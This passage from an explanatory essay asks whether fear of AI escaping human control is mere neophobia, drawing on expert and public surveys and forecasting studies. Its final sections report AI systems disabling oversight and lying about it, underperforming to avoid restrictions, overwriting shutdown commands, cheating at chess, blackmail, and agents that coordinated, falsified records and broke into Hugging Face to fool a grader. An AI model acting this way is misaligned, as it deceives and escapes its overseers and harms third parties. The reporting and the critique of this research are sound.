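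The kind of knowledge also matters, as some kinds seem to make people more worried. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, cite research by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI riskier. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asked about "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the experts who knew the term, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well.

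That finding doesn't show that studying safety makes people worry, because worried people are more likely to study safety. But it is the opposite of what we would expect if the fear came from unfamiliarity. Knowing how to get a good summary out of a chatbot is different from knowing how engineers might lose control of one, and there is no reason to expect both to affect a person's fears in the same way.

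*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured belief in catastrophe itself. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 and then answered objections from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. Before the event and again after it, 89 people in the audience estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment.

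Beforehand, people who had heard little about such arguments gave estimates similar to those of people who had heard a lot. Afterwards, 9 of the 15 people with little familiarity had raised their estimates and none had lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts had raised their estimates, and two had lowered them.

So the newcomers didn't arrive more afraid than everyone else, but they became more afraid when somebody gave them reasons. They may have been too easily persuaded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. People who choose to attend such a talk are also unusual, and their typical estimate was about 50% before it began. The survey also measured how familiar people were with the arguments, not with AI.

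### Experts and the public

Experts have lived with AI for longer than the public, so the charge would lead us to expect them to fear it less. In general they do. Brauner and colleagues put the same 71 statements to 119 academics who work on AI and compared their answers with those of the German public. The experts' average risk rating was +19, against the public's +35. The results for four of the statements are more complicated:

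| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | +44 | +57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | +31 | +42 |
| can recreate itself | +12 | +21 | +60 | +52 |
| knows everything about me | +35 | +44 | +74 | +61 |

These are positions on a scale from "will not happen" to "will happen", not probabilities. On average, the public leaned towards thinking that AI will escape human control within ten years, while the experts leaned towards thinking it won't. But the experts saw more risk than the public did in AI that can recreate itself and in AI that knows everything about them. We wouldn't expect those exceptions if familiarity simply calmed people down.

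The exceptions may partly be noise, because each expert also rated only 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each statement. Brauner and colleagues found the experts through their own contacts and by emailing researchers. More than half of them described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, not as experts.

American results are similar. Pew Research Center reported in 2025 that 51% of the public said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15% of AI experts.

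Familiarity is one explanation for the gap. Another is that people who expect AI to do harm are less likely to choose a career in it. Experts may also know better what the systems can't do, in which case the gap comes from the public's ignorance, and people can be ignorant about old technologies as well as new ones. Brauner and colleagues mention research from 1998 in which experts and the public still differed markedly about nuclear waste, more than forty years after the first nuclear power stations opened. Attitudes and moral values explained more of the perceived risk than knowledge did.

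They also mention that health experts tend to take the risks of smoking and obesity more seriously than the public does. Cigarettes are very familiar, which may be part of why people underestimate their risks. Even if using AI every day does make people less afraid, they might be less afraid than they should be.

### Public concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. The latest figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

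| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 59 |

The June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so the changes since 2023 among adults as a whole are too small to mean much. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

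If fear of AI is neophobia, we would expect the jump between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT had just come out and many people had something new to be nervous about. But we would also expect the nervousness to wear off as they got used to it. Concern stayed where it was, although Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024 (the wording of the question had changed).

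Young adults' concern about AI is the hardest to explain as neophobia. They stand out for how much they use AI, yet their concern has risen most, by 24 points in five years. If familiarity reduced the fear, theirs should have fallen first. In the February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next two decades, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

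Still, a defender of the charge can fairly reply that AI itself has changed. Someone who got used to a chatbot that wrote limericks in 2022 hasn't necessarily got used to agents that work for hours on their own, so AI may be new again every few months. But if every new model makes AI new again, no trend in public opinion could count against the charge. The tech panic cycle has the same defect, because its defenders can always say the peak is still to come.

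The percentages also don't show how any one person's feelings changed. People who took up chatbots may have become calmer while people who avoided them became more worried. Young people may also have reasons for concern that have little to do with novelty or losing control. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. A graduate who can't find a first job may worry about AI because it has become an ordinary part of office life.

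### Fear of other new technologies

There is less evidence on whether people who fear AI also fear other new things. In a separate sample of 490 Americans, Stein and colleagues found that attitudes to AI correlated at 0.68 with attitudes to robots and at 0.60 with attitudes to voice assistants such as Alexa. These correlations are strong, but many people think of robots as AI, and voice assistants are a kind of AI, so the attitudes would probably be related even without a general fear of new things.

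A broader measure was a weaker predictor. Brauner and colleagues asked Germans how readily they take up new technology in general, and the answers correlated at only −0.15 with the perceived risk of AI. The answers no longer predicted perceived risk once the researchers accounted for age, gender and AI readiness. A general reluctance to take up new technology therefore explains little of why some Germans think AI is riskier than others do.

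Comparisons between countries give the charge a little more support. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) cites studies in which Germans were less accepting than Chinese people of several technologies, including facial recognition and smart homes. That might be because Germans are warier of new technology in general, but it might also be because they feel more strongly about privacy. One study it cites, by Sindermann and others, found that Germans accepted AI less than Chinese participants did but found no such difference in fear of it.

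### Few studies ask about loss of control

The biggest weakness in this evidence is that hardly any of it is about AI escaping human control. Pew asks about AI in daily life. Stein and colleagues designed their scale to measure a single overall attitude, so someone who hates AI-generated art could get the same score as someone who expects a machine takeover.

Even questionnaires that mention control often measure something else. *The influence of college students' AI literacy on perceived usefulness* quotes a definition of AI anxiety as fear of "losing control over artificial intelligence", but the components it lists include anxiety about learning to use AI and about losing one's job. People who know how to use AI are likely to be less anxious about learning to use it. The "lack of control" measure in *Suspicious of AI?* covers whether people feel that AI makes them unable to influence important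 areas of their own lives, such as work and family. A warehouse worker whose shifts are set by software could feel this way even if the software does exactly what the employer wants.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure fear of extinction or loss of control together with personality, knowledge or AI use. Kestin and Soares measured belief in catastrophe and familiarity with the arguments, but not personality or AI use. Brauner and colleagues asked directly about control, but reported the answers only as averages for experts and for the public.

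The closest study is *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, October 2026), which measured personality, AI literacy and several attitudes to ChatGPT, including seeing it as a danger to humanity. Among 472 people in Serbia, those with negative attitudes to AI in general were more likely to see ChatGPT as an existential threat. Among women, openness was associated with more positive views of ChatGPT. These results partly support the charge, but ChatGPT is an odd thing to ask about, since researchers who worry about loss of control could consistently say that ChatGPT itself is no danger to humanity.

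A better test would follow the same people for several years, asking them how likely AI is to escape human control, how much they use it and how they feel about new things generally. If their estimates fell as they got used to a model and rose only when a more capable one came out, researchers would still have to find out whether people were reacting to the new model's novelty or its abilities. They could show some people an unfamiliar system with modest abilities and others a familiar one that had just become much more capable. Neophobes should be more afraid of the unfamiliar system.

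## How much weight does expert opinion carry?

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported in *MIT Technology Review* that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. If he was right, other people had good reason to worry less, whatever the source of their worry. But researchers have disputed his finding and several later ones, usually because of the wording of the question.

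### Etzioni's question

Etzioni's evidence was a one-question survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent to 193 of its fellows in March 2016. The question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, as defined by Nick Bostrom. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows (41%) answered. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

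Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts believed AI threatened humanity. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that he had never asked the experts whether AI was a threat. Russell, who was among those giving the warning, had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey. Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, thought other experts tended to underestimate how long superintelligence might take. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change.

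They preferred a survey that Bostrom had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013, which did ask about consequences. One of its groups was the 100 most-cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". That total is hard to interpret too, because someone who expected mass unemployment but no danger of extinction could have contributed to it. The results also depend on which experts were asked. Müller (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, notes that another group, from a conference on the philosophy of AI, mostly did no technical work and often distrusted claims that progress would be easy.

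### Surveys of researchers since then

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied (15%). Some of them estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

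Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was invited to take the survey but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many other sceptics had refused for the same reason, the median would be too high. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so people preoccupied with extinction can't have produced the figure. This answers the charge of bias well, but it also means that many of these experts were guessing.

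Their guesses were sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked other respondents a narrower question, either only about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI or only about the next 100 years. A narrower question should get a lower answer, yet one of these got a median of 10%. Grace also discusses a 2023 study in which people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower after researchers mentioned some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X". She notes that researchers have seen this effect only once, and doubts that someone who writes 5% believes the probability is close to zero. The survey is still good evidence that some people who work in AI are worried, but it is a poor basis for calculating how worried to be.

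In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyses 4,260 replies, which came from 4.3% of those invited. The paper's stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The team didn't ask for probabilities. One of their questions was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 10.6% mentioned malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 3.4% existential risk.

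The team then wrote a popular article for Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answered in the headline that their survey "suggests not". This is close to Etzioni's mistake. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, though most insure against it. Similarly, a researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading.

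Some answers about losing control also fell under other labels, "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk would bring the total to at most 8.4%, close to the figure for misinformation. Even so, more than nine in ten researchers named something else, and 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely it was that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimate as 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or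 surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

These numbers don't measure loss of control exactly. A takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count, while a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI might. The experts also answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The numbers still suggest that much of the disagreement about danger comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become. Similarly, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

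In a smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Severin Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, though 25 people are too few to represent the field. Paul Christiano expects this automation to produce superintelligence.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which the plaintiffs in the September antitrust suit later cited. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

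The AI workers who signed the open letter asked the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also stresses that the signatories weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

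Someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely could therefore have signed, just as someone who expects a safe voyage can ask for lifeboats. The signatories also chose themselves, and nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the statement and disagreed with it. Kestin and Soares think self-selection partly explains why their Harvard audience's median estimate was about ten times the researchers' 5%. The letter shows that more than a thousand of the people building AI are concerned enough about its pace to say so publicly, but it doesn't show what share of them expect a disaster.

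### Yann LeCun's reasons

LeCun is the most prominent dissenter, and he has better arguments than the one about coffee. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the case he made on the Lex Fridman podcast in 2024. He expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would give developers time to correct problems. He thought an AI that tried to manipulate somebody would have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as smart and would work like a spam filter. He also thought that breakthroughs would spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies.

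Only the last of these relies on the history of technology, and none is a charge of neophobia. Assistants that work like spam filters may well protect people against ordinary scams, but they would work less well against a system inside an AI company that is more capable than anything the public can use. In the interview study, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research to themselves. The assistants would also have to reliably act in their owners' interests, and part of the worry is that they might not. LeCun's case is strongest if progress is gradual, because then there would be time to find out whether the assistants could be trusted.

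Many researchers have also doubted that current methods can produce such systems. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. If those members are right, the danger depends on a breakthrough that nobody has made yet. Their doubts are less persuasive now because they answered before AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026. Still, an AI that can prove theorems might not be able to run a company.

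### Are insiders worse judges?

According to the subtitle of Philip Ball's article in The New World, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Ball recalls that when CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon pointed to the OpenAI hacking incident, which anyone could have read about in the news. Nobody seemed curious about how Evan Hubinger had arrived at a 10% chance of extinction, which Ball thinks Hubinger "plucked out of thin air". Ball is equally critical of optimists such as Demis Hassabis, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade astonishes people who develop drugs.

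Ball is right that knowing how to train a neural network doesn't qualify someone to predict the end of the world, but that doesn't mean working in the industry makes people too alarmed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI. They also cite the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. If this applies to AI, we should be suspicious of both insiders who sound sure of doom and commentators who sound sure there is nothing to fear.

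Researchers have checked some predictions about AI, and outsiders did not do well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 experts on various global risks and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later compared their forecasts with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on four tests of AI.

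| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including ones about nuclear weapons and green energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Typical individuals in both groups did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends. So the experts' advantage was modest, but it was on AI, where Ball would expect them to do worse.

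Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040, and it did so in less than a year. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

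People who worry about catastrophe have done fairly well at forecasting AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which three-quarters of participants gave more than a 10% chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly about right. However, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that they overestimated public attention to AI.

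Since publishing the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive. The changes may be a sensible response to new evidence, but they also show how uncertain the dates are. The forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, not whether people will lose control of it.

### Predicting abilities and predicting catastrophe

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk of extinction, defined as a population below 5,000. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, reports that the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. After months of argument, the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. It comes from only 29 people, and experts on AI risk may have chosen the subject because it worried them. But superforecasters have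 no record of predicting unprecedented events decades ahead, so their lower figure doesn't deserve automatic trust either.

The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their forecasts of extinction, so short-term accuracy doesn't show everyone else which forecast of extinction to follow. Nobody has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, because none has happened. Someone who correctly predicted the Olympiad result has shown some skill at predicting AI's abilities, but predicting a catastrophe also requires judging what goals capable systems will have, whether people will notice a problem and whether they will be able to fix it.

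However, an AI's abilities do affect the risk, and most forecasters think so. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are a little lower than before because not everyone answered the later survey.) So by their own reasoning, the superforecasters should become more worried if AI advances faster than they expected, though they might still be much less worried than the experts.

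### Where the two sides part

Even when experts can't agree on a probability, it is useful to know what they disagree about. Koçak and colleagues collected the arguments about AI's risks and effects in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately broke down each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. Two doctoral students then checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation.

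The process produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk. Of these, 209 concerned existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired every pessimistic argument with every optimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. The table compares each kind of premise's share of the root disagreements with the share expected if people disagreed about every kind equally often.

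| Kind of disagreement | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions accounted for the rest. The disagreement between LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

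Koçak and colleagues don't try to explain why anyone holds a view, and they give no count of guests who attribute the fear to culture or a wish for status. But the optimistic arguments they highlight are about machines. Ten guests argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, and others argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it and evolution doesn't. When experts have two or three hours to explain why they aren't worried, these are the kinds of reasons they tend to give, and calling the other side neophobic would not answer them or support them. (Puranam, as it happens, teaches at INSEAD, where Kets de Vries made that charge.)

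The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and their stated reasons may not be their real ones. But Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that they disagreed more about causes and forecasts than about values. The project produced little agreement, but experiments can narrow disputes about causes. For example, researchers can already test existing models to see whether training leads them to hide their behaviour or resist correction.

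## What have AI systems done that bears on the fear?

Calling a fear a phobia implies that it exceeds the evidence, so the charge against people who fear uncontrollable AI depends partly on what AI systems do. When ITIF gave its Luddite Award to AI "alarmists" in January 2016, its targets were relying mostly on arguments about machines that nobody had built. Since then, researchers have seen AI systems cheat, mislead their testers and, in July 2026, break into another company. They disagree about whether this confirms the theoretical argument about loss of control or mostly reflects bad experiments and careless management.

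### The evidence up to February 2026

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviewed the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. Yoshua Bengio chaired the project, but sceptics took part too. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich were senior advisers.

"Loss of control" here means cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require an AI system with the ability and tendency to undermine human control, and the opportunity to do so, for instance through access to cloud computers.

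Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would allow it. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Some also did worse on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. But models did such things mainly in laboratories, and they usually failed in basic ways or somebody noticed. They also lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that nobody could reliably say whether the behaviour seen so far would develop into such a risk.

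One of the clearer laboratory findings comes from an experiment in which models played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

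AI systems also cheat without being provoked. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. A model that cheats at chess endangers nobody, but its cheating is an example of the gap between measured success and what people want, which worries Paul Christiano and others.

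### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, think much of this research repeats an old mistake. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. By 1978 Francine Patterson, who had raised a gorilla called Koko, was claiming that language was no longer exclusive to humans.

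The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for other chimpanzees in the African jungle. But he recorded every session, analysed the signs statistically, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's famous sixteen-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

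"Scheming" is the term for an AI system secretly and strategically pursuing goals that people didn't intend. Summerfield and colleagues think research on it has similar faults:

- **It relies on anecdotes.** In a much-quoted story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The story usually omits that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf.
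- **It often lacks control conditions.** The chess researchers counted some unexpected moves as hacking, in case the model was trying to confuse its opponent. It may just have been playing badly.
- **It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming.** A model that has orders both to finish its problems and to shut down has to disobey one of them. If it wavered in the same way between two desserts, nobody would see a threat to humanity.
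- **It describes models as if they had human minds.** An actor who plays a gangster convincingly hasn't revealed a wish to hurt anyone.

They also object to contrived scenarios. In one study, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and used this to blackmail him. The researchers acknowledged that they had put the model under strong pressure and blocked other ways for it to reach its goal.

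These are good reasons to distrust any claim about how often models scheme. Some researchers had already said so. One team, whose model hid an insider trade from its manager in a simulated company, called the result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely such behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues don't think scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They also accept the finding about o3, because rewriting the board can't be mistaken for a bad move.

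The comparison with an actor is less reassuring when a model can use real computers, because its actions then have real effects. An AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete the company's files even if it is only "playing a part". The laboratory studies couldn't show whether models would do anything similar outside the scenarios researchers had written for them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

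In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of their ability to attack software through a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

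About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined in. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no human directed the individual steps.

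METR traces the attack to the agents' attempts to get a passing score. Some 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete in the required way, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers. But in their messages they assumed that the automated grader would also check how they had got those answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. METR infers that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had never set up such a check.

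The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, saying that it was useful to the group's research on cheating and that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

Agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions. METR found falsified steps in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, though all of these were small, obvious trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote about fooling the automated grader, not people. This is less sinister than a plot against humanity, but a falsified record still misleads anyone who relies on it.

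Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know, and Hugging Face cut off their access the next day. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that, but METR's investigation didn't cover this.

METR's account has other limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR says Sol made mistakes, often adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying, and might have been deceptive without anyone noticing. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, although METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. Even so, the account is much better evidence than anyone had for blaming AI for the outages of November 2026.

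*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions online. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) adds that the agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. Summerfield and colleagues wrote their critique at the same institute.

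The Hugging Face incident avoids some of the faults they identified. Hugging Face is a real company, nobody asked the agents to play a villain, and their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. But there was no control group, and the impossible tasks put the agents under much the same pressure that researchers deliberately apply in contrived experiments. The 700 agents also do not count as 700 independent observations, because they ran on only two models and read one another's messages. If a few influential agents had proposed something else, most of the others might have done that instead.

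### Did people cause the failure?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that, in technical terms, the system didn't fail. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules, they argue, harmful shortcuts are the logical result. Like Philip Ball, they object that talk of misalignment takes the blame off the company, because it treats the company's misconduct as a technical mystery. They would rather hold companies legally liable, which doesn't require settling whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

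METR's findings support part of this. OpenAI had turned off safeguards, including filters that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many took on work that other agents assigned them.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that people made mistakes. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief, says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. But the panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it "came together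 in a real system, not a laboratory".

The two explanations are compatible. If a badly maintained boiler explodes, its owner is responsible, but engineers still need to find out why the pressure rose. The claim that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do is also close to Christiano's worry about training for measured success. Blaming OpenAI is therefore a weak argument against the fear, unless companies can be relied on to avoid such mistakes with more capable systems.

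Liability might make companies more careful. But as the panel points out, some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover, and no company could compensate anyone after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn against reading human intentions into what agents write. The panel describes words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also writes in its brief that some agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. What a model writes can also be a poor guide to why it acts. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer, but their written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

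METR's inference about the agents' motives is therefore less certain than its count of the agents. But the inference rests on their behavior as well as their stated reasons, since most of their activity before the attack went into ways of fooling the grader. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems also happened whatever the agents' motives were, if they had any.

### How far is this from losing control?

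Bengio and colleagues wrote in their February assessment that AI systems couldn't yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. That claim now looks out of date, because the agents in the July incident coordinated an attack over several days. Someone who fears that capable AI agents will break rules, work together and tamper with records isn't going beyond the evidence.

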